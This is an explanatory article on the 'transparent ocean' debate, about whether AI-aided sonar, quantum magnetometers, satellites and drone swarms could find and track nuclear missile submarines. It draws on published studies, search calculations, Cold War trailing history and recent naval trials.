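# The transparent ocean problem: could AI-enabled sensing expose nuclear missile submarines?

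## Why nuclear powers hide missiles at sea, and what AI might change

A ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India operate them. The submarines stay underwater for weeks or months at a time, and their main protection is that outsiders don't know where they are. The transparent ocean problem is the worry that artificial intelligence, applied to better sensors and to the combined data from many of them, could let an enemy find submerged submarines and follow them reliably enough to attack them.

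### Second strike, counterforce and crisis stability

A country that threatens to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons needs some of its own to survive the attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such an attack a secure second strike. An enemy who believes the country has this ability has little reason to attack. Counterforce, an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons that aims to prevent or limit retaliation, threatens this ability. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that improvements in sensors and weapon accuracy are making counterforce easier.

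A crisis becomes more dangerous if counterforce looks feasible, even when nobody wants a war. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Missile silos can undermine it because they cannot move, so an attacker knows their coordinates years in advance. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual survey, point out that one missile with several separately aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. Leaders who expect to lose their silos may feel pressure to fire first. Russia and the United States have for decades given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert.

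Bombers have a similar weakness because they sit at known airfields. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to damage several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, cutting the fleet from about 67 to about 60. Missiles on trucks are harder to hit because an attacker has to find them first, but they are on land, where satellites and aircraft can look for them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, argues that robust surveillance could in principle lower a government's confidence in its mobile missiles. The data would have to be accurate, plentiful and fast enough to guide a strike.

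Seawater is a better hiding place than any of these. Light and radar waves fade quickly in it, but sound carries a long way, so hunters mostly have to listen for submarines, which mostly have to stay quiet to avoid them. Seawater hides a submarine only once it has dived. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, assumes that satellites can detect any submarine in port or on the surface, which makes a boat under repair about as exposed as a parked bomber. A second strike therefore depends on how many boats a country has at sea, and for some countries that number is very small.

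### Open oceans and bastions

The United States relies on the size of the ocean to hide its missile submarines. They patrol the Atlantic and Pacific largely alone, with direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of water. According to Stefanick, their security depends on making even the first steps of a search impractical, so the US Navy does not have to assign many other ships to guard them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists 14 boats, about 12 of them operational, with around 1,000 warheads between them.

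Russia and China cannot rely on distance in the same way. Their boats are easier for American attack submarines (built to hunt ships and other submarines) to detect, and American allies near their ports can watch them leave. Both countries therefore keep their missile submarines in bastions, defended sea areas near home. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas, the Sea of Okhotsk and the waters off Kamchatka. Analysts believe that China uses the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and perhaps parts of the East China Sea and the shallow Bohai Gulf. In a bastion, the defender can bring up aircraft, warships and its own attack submarines, lay mines and fix sensors to the seabed, but the forces guarding it are unavailable for other missions. Countries are not bound to either the open ocean or a bastion, and in a crisis they could send boats out of a bastion or pull them back in.

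American submarines rely on having more water around them than a hunter can search. Russian submarines stay in a much smaller area, but a hunter has to get into it and survive there. A sensor with a very long range would presumably do the most damage to the American method, while cheap, expendable underwater drones might matter more against a Russian bastion.

Britain and France also patrol the open ocean, with far fewer boats. Each has four missile submarines and is committed to keeping at least one at sea at all times, which France has done since 1972, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Britain now meets that commitment with little margin. Kristensen and Korda report that delayed maintenance has stretched its patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 days in recent years. Britain has no other nuclear weapons of its own, so an enemy might have to find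 only one submarine on a given day. China has six boats, one of them on near-continuous patrol.

### From a signal to a disarming strike

Navies hunt submarines all the time, mostly to protect ships. Strategic anti-submarine warfare is the special case of finding, following and, if ordered, destroying an enemy's missile submarines. For AI to threaten a second strike by this route, a whole chain of things has to go right:

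1. Sensors pick up some trace of the submarine, such as a faint sound, an echo or a magnetic disturbance.
2. AI separates that trace from the background noise and combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, a step known as data fusion.
3. The attacker follows every missile submarine at sea, at the same time, and keeps following.
4. Weapons reach all of them before any of them fires.
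5. Leaders trust the result enough to order the attack, or leaders on the other side fear that they do.

Most excitement about new sensors concerns the first two steps, but a single detection reveals a submarine's position only briefly. Suppose a satellite or seabed cable detects a submarine once, and the boat then moves off at five knots (about 9 kilometres an hour). Twelve hours later it could be anywhere in a circle of some 39,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Switzerland. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, hunters who want to be able to attack the boat must keep sensors where they think it operates, share the data quickly, use it to steer further searches, and be confident that they have found a missile submarine. Each false alarm uses up a weapon or ties up a search aircraft, and reduces their leaders' trust.

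To prevent retaliation, an attacker would also have to destroy every submarine. Even with a 90 per cent chance of destroying any given submarine, which would be remarkably high, the attacker would run a one-in-ten risk of retaliation from a single boat. Against eight boats, if each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. At least one would survive more often than not, and by the Congressional Research Service's figures an American boat carries roughly 80 warheads. But the assumption of independence favours the defender, because a breakthrough that works against one submarine probably works against its sister ships as well. If all eight attempts succeeded or failed together, the chance of destroying every boat would be 90 per cent.

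How much certainty an attacker would want is a matter of judgement. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that even a small chance that one weapon would survive could deter an attack. A government that already believed nuclear war was coming might accept a higher risk.

The last step in the chain can happen without the others. A government that wrongly believes an enemy is following its submarines may still ready its other missiles for immediate launch, or order the submarines to do something rash.

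### The case that stealth is running out

Bryan Clark, a former submariner and aide to the head of the US Navy, set out an early and influential version of this worry in *The Emerging Era in Undersea Warfare*, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Clark (2015) describes the past century as a contest between hiders and finders in which the method of finding keeps changing. Hunters relied on radio and radar in the world wars, then on passive sonar, which listens for the sound a submarine makes, in the Cold War. Navies responded by making submarines quieter. Clark thinks this response is becoming less effective because each further decibel of quieting costs exponentially more, and new detection methods do not depend on the submarine's noise.

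One such method is low-frequency active sonar. Active sonar sends out sound and detects the echo, and most naval sets work between 1,000 and 10,000 hertz. Sound below 1,000 hertz travels further but locates the target less precisely, and Clark expects computers to sharpen the result much as software sharpens a photograph. Another method uses the noise already in the sea. A computer predicts how the waves, animals and seismic activity should sound at a given spot, compares that with what the sensors pick up, and looks for places where a hull is reflecting or blocking sound. Clark also lists detecting tiny changes on the ocean's surface, detecting a submarine's underwater wake, and using lasers or light-emitting diodes tuned to colours that water absorbs less.

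Scientists had known most of the physics for decades, but Clark thought processors had now become fast enough to run detailed models of the ocean in real time. Without such a model, nobody can tell a submarine's tiny disturbance from the ocean's own. Clark called this "big data" rather than AI, but people now expect AI to do the same job. In an email quoted in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015), Clark wrote that "the advantage provided by stealth will continue to diminish."

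Clark, however, was mainly concerned with American submarines working close to a hostile coast. He proposed keeping crewed boats some 200 nautical miles offshore, in Breaking Defense's account, and sending drones in. An American missile submarine on patrol has no need to go near such a coast. Clark also expected many attacks to drive a submarine off without sinking it. That is enough to protect a convoy, but it could be disastrous in a disarming strike, because the submarine would still have its missiles and its crew would know that a war had begun. He thought the same computing power would also help submarines hide, through decoys, jamming and a kind of noise cancellation. His study gives good reason to take the new signals seriously, but it does not try to show that anyone could follow a whole fleet across an open ocean.

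David Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering at City St George's, University of London, goes further in a 2025 article for The Conversation, which describes different sensors. Satellite radar would search for ripples and temperature differences on the surface. Quantum magnetometers, which are extremely sensitive to magnetic fields, could in theory detect a steel hull from tens of kilometres away. The fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic could double as microphones, because pressure waves in the water slightly strain the fibre. Hundreds of uncrewed surface vessels would carry sonar and magnetometers around the ocean and share their data.

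Stupples gives AI a larger role than Clark gave computers. It would combine data from different sensors, so that an odd sound, inconclusive alone, becomes a confident detection when magnetometer and satellite data support it. It would also keep watch without tiring, learn how submarine commanders behave, and forecast where a boat is likely to go next. Forecasting is the most relevant of these to doubts about whether trackers can follow a moving submarine, because a good forecast would shrink the area they must search after losing contact. By the 2030s, Stupples writes, the oceans "may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar".

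He calls this vision "technically ambitious" and grants that layers of temperature and salt distort signals and make algorithms less reliable. He believes better AI will steadily reduce those obstacles. But the detection range he gives for magnetometers is theoretical, and his working example, the US Navy's autonomous vessel Sea Hunter, followed a diesel-electric submarine, not a missile submarine. He does not estimate how many sensors an ocean would need or how many false alarms they would raise. He allows that transparency could make surprise attack less tempting or could set off a new and destabilising race for secrecy.

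Other proponents focus more on trailing submarines than on watching the whole sea. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, imagines AI coordinating swarms of autonomous or remotely controlled uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs). They are small, slow and hard for a submarine to hear, and the submarine can hardly use active sonar against them without revealing itself. Baker concedes that UUVs still lack the necessary endurance and sonar, and that sending data from deep water in real time "remains a distant aspiration", but she expects capable ones to arrive eventually. She also warns that trailing could create risks before it works well. A crew might misread a drone that strayed too close, and a government that thought its submarines were exposed might face the "use it or lose it" pressure usually associated with missile silos.

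AI might also speed up the science behind undersea sensing. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 there would be a century's worth of progress, and the newest American missile submarines, built to serve for decades, would face sensors their designers never planned for. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast, but it shows why even a sound assessment of today's sensors may not hold for a submarine's whole service life.

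The main technical replies reject the nearer-term forecasts. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that AI improves only the processing of passive sonar, and only incrementally, while Stefanick expects the new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them. The dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether a navy could find all of an enemy's missile submarines and track them long enough to destroy them. The second is what governments would do if a navy could, or if they merely believed it could.

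## What physics and search calculations show

To find a missile submarine, a navy needs a signal that stands out from the ocean's background noise, and enough sensors or time to cover all the water where the submarine might be. Physicists can roughly estimate both requirements. Navies keep the real noise levels of their submarines secret, so the public estimates give only a sense of scale.

### How far sonar can hear

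Engineers use the passive sonar equation to work out whether a listener can detect a submarine:

SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

The source level (SL) is how loud the submarine is, and the transmission loss (TL) is how much its sound fades on the way to the listener. The noise level (NL) is the background noise where the listener is. Array gain (AG) is the improvement from combining many underwater microphones to favour sound from one direction. The detection threshold (DT) is how strong the signal must be, relative to the remaining noise, for a person or program to report a submarine without too many mistakes. All five are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 10 multiplies the power by ten.

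In an example with invented numbers, a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, the noise is 70, the array gain is 15 and the detection threshold is 5. The listener can then detect the submarine if its sound loses no more than 60 decibels on the way. If sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 times the logarithm of the distance in metres, so the detection range is one kilometre. If AI improved the processing by 6 decibels, the allowable loss would rise to 66 and the range would double to two kilometres. Since 6 decibels is a factor of four in power, doubling the range takes a fourfold improvement in processing. Making the next submarine 6 decibels quieter would cancel the gain.

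Real seas don't follow this rule closely. Where the surface and seabed trap sound, it can fade more slowly with distance, so the same gain adds more range. But a rough or muddy bottom can also absorb the sound. Stefanick cites measurements near China's Hainan Island in which transmission loss changed by 20 to 30 decibels with small changes in direction. Noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, growing ship traffic has recently raised noise by about 10 decibels a decade, which under spherical spreading would cut a listener's range by two-thirds.

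The best public illustration of this uncertainty is a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. The study modelled how far away American sonar could hear Chinese submarines, using either an array towed behind a ship or SOSUS, a system of long arrays on the seabed. Broadband detection relies on the submarine's overall noise, while narrowband detection relies on particular tones from its machinery.

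| Sonar and method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed array, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed array, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Seabed array, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Seabed array, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

A broadband seabed array might detect a slow submarine at 5 kilometres or at 52. A line across the strait would need 25 arrays at the shorter range and three at the longer. Missile submarines on patrol can go slowly, so the left-hand column matters more.

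Active sonar can detect even a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo. In the Yellow Sea, a sonar operating at 10,000 hertz typically has a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth.

Climate change is also altering the transmission loss. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* explains that warmer surface water bends sound down into cooler layers, which can shorten sonar ranges. *Climate Change and Military Power* compares simulated sound transmission in 1970–1999 with a hypothetical 2070–2099. In the later period, detection is significantly harder in the North Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay, and moderately harder in the Greenland Sea, the Philippine Sea and the Sea of Japan. There are only modest changes near Tenerife and no significant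 increase in transmission loss in the South China Sea. Warming might therefore help British and French submarines more than Chinese ones. The simulations cover changes in temperature and salinity. Other changes, such as more shipping noise or new kinds of sensor, could strengthen or reverse the effect.

### Missed submarines and false alarms

A detector can miss a submarine that is there or report one that isn't, and making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) gives numbers for this tradeoff in an unusual proposal to detect antineutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that seawater cannot block. The paper models a 20,000-tonne underwater detector in the Strait of Gibraltar and a submarine passing at 18 knots. In the model, the detector records an average of 1.6 counts from the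 submarine and 0.1 from the background.

If the operators raise the alarm at a single count, they detect 82 per cent of submarines, with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in each six-hour window. If they wait for three counts, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.02 per cent, but they detect only 25 per cent of submarines. In 18 per cent of transits the detector records nothing, so no program can distinguish those transits from an empty strait.

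Sonar data are much richer, but they have a similar limit. For any set of data and any tolerated rate of false alarms, the chance of detection has a maximum. AI can bring a navy closer to that maximum than older methods, which rely on simplified descriptions of messy ocean noise. A navy can also raise the maximum by collecting more data, with longer arrays or longer recordings. But longer arrays need bigger vehicles, and the ocean scrambles sound over time and distance, so the extra data help less and less. According to Stefanick, the most successful neural networks in this field work alongside models of ocean physics, and published ones still do worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. The US Navy tried AI-powered sonar at a Pacific exercise in 2026, as Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*.

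Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem because missile submarines are so rare. Stefanick writes that searching a large area can involve thousands or millions of decisions every hour. At a million decisions an hour, a detector that wrongly reports a submarine once in a million decisions produces 24 false alarms a day.

Data fusion can remove many false alarms, since independent sensors seldom make the same mistake in the same place. But a tracking program links successive detections into a path, and false alarms can form plausible paths too. Above a certain density of false alarms, the program can lose the real submarine even with unlimited computing power. Sending every sensor's raw data to one place helps the program find weaker targets, but requires far more communication than sending only whether each sensor detected something.

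Searchers who detect a submarine may still not know what type it is. Finabel (2026), a European military cooperation body, notes that passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones. An attacker trying to disarm an enemy could therefore waste effort on the wrong boats.

### Magnetism, lasers and radar

Much of the hope for a transparent ocean rests on detecting signals other than sound. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) suggests that quantum sensors could detect a submarine's magnetic field and mass with unprecedented sensitivity, "potentially negating stealth advantages". The sensors may well be that sensitive, but the added sensitivity increases detection range very little.

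A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the distortion weakens with the cube of distance. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about one kilometre and mentions claims of six kilometres for new quantum magnetometers. Extending the range from one kilometre to six requires 6³, or 216, times the sensitivity. A sensor ten times as sensitive has only slightly more than twice the range, as Coy (2025) points out in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*. Stupples mentions "tens of kilometres", but even 20 kilometres would require 8,000 times the sensitivity needed at one kilometre. A more sensitive sensor also picks up more natural magnetic noise, and Stefanick expects decoys to fool it easily.

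Other local effects are no more promising. Natural noise masks a submarine's electric field beyond tens of metres, and gravity measurements from ships and aircraft are too coarse, with a resolution of one to ten kilometres. Antineutrino detectors could conceivably monitor a narrow strait, but Hallsjö estimates that the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would need about 133 of them to match one at Gibraltar. Slow submarines also give off a weaker signal. If reactor power rises with the cube of speed, as Hallsjö assumes, the Gibraltar detector would register about 0.12 counts from a submarine passing at 5 knots, compared with 1.6 at 18 knots.

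A satellite could cover far more water than any of these. It could fire laser pulses into the sea and look for reflections from a hull. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,000 metres a second, and Stefanick assumes it would need at least three pulses to detect a submarine 10 metres across, which works out to about 2,000 pulses a second. At roughly one joule per pulse, that requires a 2-kilowatt laser. For comparison, laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. The 2-kilowatt laser would scan only a single line beneath the satellite, so scanning a useful width of ocean would take much more power. Any other object 10 metres across would look like a submarine. Clouds block the beam completely, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time.

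Radar works through clouds and can be used to look for traces of a submarine's wake on the surface. Both superpowers studied this from the 1970s. Satellite radar can detect a fast submarine just below the surface, but the chance of detection drops sharply if the submarine is deep or slow, or if the wind is strong. Missile submarines can patrol deep and slowly, and Stefanick finds no evidence that satellite radar can detect them with high probability and few false alarms. He thinks radar on aircraft or drones might do better against attack submarines hunting in shallow bastions, where they have less room to dive and may need to move quickly.

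### How long a search would take

A navy with a working sensor still has to search for submarines. Stefanick works through an example, deliberately generous to the hunters, in which ten American attack submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. The Americans know that each target is somewhere in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and they send two hunters to each area. Every hunter detects anything within 10 kilometres, never raises a false alarm and never comes under attack.

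A hunter moving at 10 kilometres an hour sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, so the pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour. Against a stationary target they would finish in 63 days and be certain of finding it. A moving target can slip into water that they have already searched. The chance of finding it is then

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

where W is the width of the strip, v is the combined speed of the hunters, t is the time and A is the area. Each day gives the same small chance of finding a boat that is still hidden, so the total climbs quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

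The hunters need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine. The chance that they have found all five by then is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. After 60 days, that chance is only about 10 per cent, and there is a 28 per cent chance that they have found just one or two.

Stefanick does not calculate what a better sonar would do. The table below uses the same formula to extend his example to longer detection ranges, working from unrounded results and assuming spherical spreading.

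| Detection range | Extra sonar gain | All five found in 10 days | All five found in 60 days | Time to 95% for each boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | none | under 0.01% | 9% | 187 days |
| 20 km | 6 decibels | 0.2% | 45% | 94 days |
| 40 km | 12 decibels | 2% | 90% | 47 days |

These figures are less reassuring than Stefanick's own. An improvement of only 6 decibels raises the chance of finding all five submarines within two months from low to almost even. An "evolutionary" advance could therefore matter a good deal in a long conventional war, provided that the hunters survive and can keep track of each submarine after finding it. It would not help with a sudden disarming strike, since even with a detection range of 40 kilometres, the chance of finding all five within ten days is about one in fifty.

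Searching the open ocean is much harder. By the same formula, all ten hunters would need about 620 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single boat in 10 million square kilometres, and American boats have access to several times that area. The assumed detection range of 10 kilometres is also optimistic for the hunters, because American boats are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world.

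Better information would shorten any of these searches. The formula assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, but hunters often know more than that. Finabel describes how they can simulate many possible paths for a submarine, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as new signals arrive. Halving the search area shortens a search as much as doubling the detection range, so AI that predicted patrols well could be as valuable as AI that improved detection. Following a submarine out of port would remove the need for a search. Stefanick considers this the most plausible way to threaten a fleet, though it would tie up a large share of America's attack submarines, starting in peacetime.

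### Following a submarine with drones

Drones might trail submarines more cheaply, but they run out of energy. Chinese researchers calculated that a large underwater drone with an advanced fuel system could travel 2,780 kilometres in about 12 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour. At 19 kilometres an hour, its range would fall to 560 kilometres. A submarine could therefore exhaust such a drone in little more than a day by speeding up, though the submarine would make more noise. The drone also needs speed because passive sonar mainly shows the direction of a sound and not its distance, so a single drone has to manoeuvre around its target to locate it.

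Navies could in principle trail a submarine with a relay of drones, each handing over to a fresh one. They don't know where the submarine will go, so a replacement has to be within reach wherever a handover happens. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to one another over 10 kilometres and spaces them 10 kilometres apart across 10 million square kilometres of ocean. Each drone covers 100 square kilometres, so the navies would need 100,000 on station, plus many more in transit or under repair.

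The number of drones needed depends more on how far they can communicate undetected than on how far they can travel. A communication range of 100 kilometres would cut the number to 1,000, but a signal that carried that far would be easy to hear. Stefanick thinks that even 10 kilometres would require a loud source. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, quoted by O'Connor (2026) in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, refers to "basic problems of physics" that limit how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with a distant UUV. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that cheap drones are also too small and short of power to carry any long-range sensors.

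Far fewer than 100,000 drones might be enough if they travelled with the submarine in a pack, or if a program predicted its course. But a pack would have the same energy problem, and a single wrong prediction could make the drones lose the submarine. Small nuclear reactors could solve the energy problem, and Stefanick thinks engineers might build them within a few decades. He expects nuclear-powered drones to cost nearly as much as attack submarines, because they would need the same quieting.

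### Whether hunters or hiders gain more

Sanchez reaches a similar conclusion by considering each technology separately in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, the abstract of an MIT seminar. Sanchez says that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and that lasers and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. AI applied to passive sonar is the exception, but only as an "evolutionary" advance. Sanchez's 2026 article concludes that a threat to missile submarines is "highly unlikely" in the coming decades.

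Stefanick also argues that the same technology will help the defender more. An attack submarine that searches a bastion for months repeatedly encounters the defender's sensors. If those sensors would detect the attack submarine at twice the rate that it would detect the missile submarine, there is a two-in-three chance that they detect it first. The defender can improve these odds by adding sensors, which are cheaper to install and repair near home. It can also use active sonar freely, since hiding its sensors is less important. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead its pursuer past these sensors.

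Decoys slow the search further. A simple decoy plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and shallow water filters out the high frequencies that might reveal the decoy as a fake. If a hunter meets one decoy for every ten hours of searching and spends ten hours ruling it out, the hunter searches only half the time, which cancels the benefit of doubling its sonar range. Russia is developing a drone called Surrogat, with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Defenders can also jam sonar and radar, or feed them false targets.

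AI could make this deception more convincing by generating false submarine sounds or false messages. Stefanick expects only an incremental improvement, because simple recordings already work fairly well. He also thinks the defender has an advantage in training data, because fixed sensors in a bastion can record the local background continuously and the defender knows which passing submarines are its own.

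These arguments depend partly on Stefanick's assumptions that American, Russian and Chinese technology will improve roughly in parallel, and that Russia and China can control the air and the sea surface over their bastions. If they lost that control, enemy aircraft and ships could join the search. Local defences do little to protect a submarine far out in the Atlantic. All the search times are much shorter if the attacker already knows roughly where the submarines are.

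Sanchez judges AI by published research. Secret systems may be better, and AI may improve faster than the published record suggests, as in Pruet and colleagues' scenario. More computing power alone would not change the cube law or recover a signal lost in noise, but faster research might find a signature, or a combination of weak ones, that nobody has thought to use. Stefanick urges the United States to keep testing new sensor ideas for this reason. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) makes a similar qualification when it says that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now".

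## What naval experience, trials and expert forecasts show

During the Cold War, the US Navy exposed much of the Soviet missile submarine fleet without AI. Its attack submarines were far quieter than the Soviet boats, so they could follow one on patrol and stay close enough to sink it if war broke out.

### How the US Navy trailed Soviet submarines

A trail usually began in port. From the early 1960s American satellites could spot crews preparing a submarine for sea, according to a history published by the Submarine Force Museum, while Norwegian intelligence ships and listening stations in Japan picked up electronic signs of a departure. SOSUS arrays off northern Norway and between Greenland, Iceland and Britain then tracked the boat and guided an attack submarine towards it. The attack submarine therefore did not have to do most of the months of blind searching that Stefanick calculated.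 Intelligence officers were already fusing data by hand, with far fewer sensors than AI would have.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* describes one such mission. USS Batfish trailed a Soviet missile submarine in 1978 and returned to South Carolina after 77 days submerged, apparently without the Soviet crew noticing. According to an account quoted in the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), American submarines had shadowed nearly every Yankee-class boat, then the best Soviet missile submarine, that came within range of the United States, and could have sunk those boats before they fired.

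The Submarine Force Museum also records that Soviet missile submarines sometimes reached the Atlantic and Pacific undetected, and that American crews sometimes lost the trail. In October 1986, USS Augusta was following a Soviet attack submarine when it reportedly collided with a Soviet missile submarine that Augusta's crew had not detected. The American boat needed $2.7 million of repairs, and the Soviet one continued its patrol. Nobody tested whether the trailing submarines could have destroyed all their targets at about the same time, which a disarming strike would have required.

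According to the blog post, trailing worked only while Soviet boats were noisy and patrolled in open seas, and their crews didn't realise how often they were being followed. Then spies inside the US Navy told the Soviets about the missions, the Soviet Navy began keeping its missile submarines in bastions, and its newer boats were quieter. The US Navy announced in 1986 that it would send attack submarines into the bastions in a war. It had 96 attack submarines in 1985, by Stefanick's figures, and 50 in 2022.

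Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, conclude from American intelligence work during and after the Cold War that second-strike forces have been "far more vulnerable" than most analysts admit. The record of American submarines trailing Soviet Yankee-class submarines supports this conclusion for that class, but it is weaker evidence about today's submarines because the American advantage in quietness has shrunk.

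### Quieter boats and a collision

In 2021 the American general in charge of defending North America described Russia's newest cruise-missile submarine, the Severodvinsk, as "very quiet, nearly on a par with ours". US naval intelligence had earlier judged that Russia's Borei-class missile submarines would be only marginally noisier than the Severodvinsk. In 2009 it rated China's missile submarines as easier to detect than Russia's Akula-class attack submarines, but a retired US intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese submarines were too quiet for the US Navy to be sure of finding them at the start of a crisis. Stefanick, who collects these assessments, concludes that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines, despite better sonar and processing.

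In 2009 two missile submarines, Britain's HMS Vanguard and France's Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick cites the accident as a sign that modern submarines are hard to hear, even at very short range. It is an imperfect test because both crews were trying to stay hidden and so had little reason to use active sonar. A navy deliberately hunting for submarines would also use aircraft, ships and seabed arrays.

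The two boats collided despite having a whole ocean to hide in. This might have been bad luck, or it might mean that different navies choose similar patrol areas for similar reasons. If they do, a program that predicted those areas could shorten a search even without acoustic detection.

### What AI sonar has done in trials

The clearest public example of AI in a submarine hunt comes from Rim of the Pacific, a multinational naval exercise near Hawaii, in July 2026. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), two US Navy helicopters dropped sonobuoys (floating or hanging microphones) and fed the sound to the company's SensorMAX program. SensorMAX monitors up to eight buoys at once, twice as many as the older equipment, and helps the crew identify what they hear.

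When the crew encounters a new target, operators on the ground label the recording, retrain the model in under five minutes and send an update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Quick retraining could help with a common weakness of neural networks, which tend to do badly on sounds unlike their training data. But someone still has to recognise the new sound as a submarine before the model can learn it.

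Lockheed Martin says the exercise "proves" that crews with the system can detect and track underwater threats faster and more effectively than with traditional methods. Its announcement gives no detection range, false-alarm rate or share of submarines found, and identifies the target only as "an undersea threat". Richard Whitfield, a Lockheed Martin engineer, told Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, that in an earlier test against a standard training target his team had expected to save about five minutes in the initial detection phase and had saved seven and a half. That would be a remarkable gain if detection took ten minutes without the system, but a modest one if it took two hours.

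Even a large gain would apply only to a small area of water. Helicopters normally drop sonobuoys where someone already suspects a submarine, so SensorMAX speeds up the end of a hunt more than the beginning. The trial is consistent with Sanchez's view that AI brings "evolutionary" improvements to passive sonar.

Chinese engineers have made the much bolder claim that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent, Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. The team, led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, published its paper in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control* in August 2025. Peck mentions Chinese media reports of what seems to be the same system, which combines sonobuoy data with measurements of water temperature and salinity.

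The 5 per cent figure should not count as a sea-trial result unless the paper documents a trial. In a simulation, the researchers would choose how noisy the submarine was, how many buoys the hunters had and how well they knew its starting position. A helicopter institute would naturally study the last stage of a hunt, when aircraft are already overhead. A submarine could have very poor odds at that stage and still be safe on patrol, because the aircraft would first need to know where to search.

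### Networks and drones

Britain is buying a surveillance network called Atlantic Net. The Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026) announced an agreement in November with Ocean Infinity Solutions, a marine robotics company that will help run uncrewed vessels and sensors under the Royal Navy's direction. The role of AI is fairly modest. The ministry's earlier procurement notice, *Project Cabot* (2025), says algorithms will sort the acoustic data and send it to an operations centre, where naval staff will analyse it.

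Forces News' *Atlantic Net* (2026) describes the network as a tripwire in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain that would alert warships and aircraft to possible Russian submarines. A minimum version should be ready in September 2027 and cover three times the area by February 2028. In *Unmanned Marine Systems* (2026), the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the Navy had narrowed 26 consortia to five while choosing a contractor, and had spent £5.6 million helping them develop and demonstrate their systems. The November announcement includes no results from that work.

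A line of sensors in the gap would do little against Russian missile submarines in the Barents Sea, which can fire without crossing it. But it could warn Britain that a Russian attack submarine was coming to look for a British missile submarine, and the ministry lists protecting the nuclear deterrent among the system's purposes. Britain's biggest public purchase of this kind therefore partly supports Stefanick's argument that new sensors will help to protect missile submarines.

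China's network is larger, and less is known about its performance. US Rear Admiral Brookes (2026) told a congressional commission that China is linking sensors in the air, on the surface, underwater and on the seabed to control important sea areas and force enemy submarines to withdraw. A state shipbuilder unveiled one part, the "Underwater Great Wall" in the South China Sea, in 2015. D. Clark (2025) lists seabed microphones, buoys, autonomous vehicles and fibre-optic links to command centres on Hainan and militarised reefs. Outsiders know much more about these components than about how well they detect a quiet submarine.

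The Underwater Great Wall's location matters more than its size. It monitors choke points in the South China Sea, which American missile submarines have no need to enter, although American attack submarines hunting Chinese missile submarines might have to. Bryan Clark, who warned in a 2015 study that stealth was losing its value, has since written that new sonar alone "will not make the oceans transparent", partly because American submarines are still the world's quietest.

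According to Brookes, Chinese military academics worry that American surveillance is especially likely to detect their submarines as they leave port, a problem the Soviets also had.

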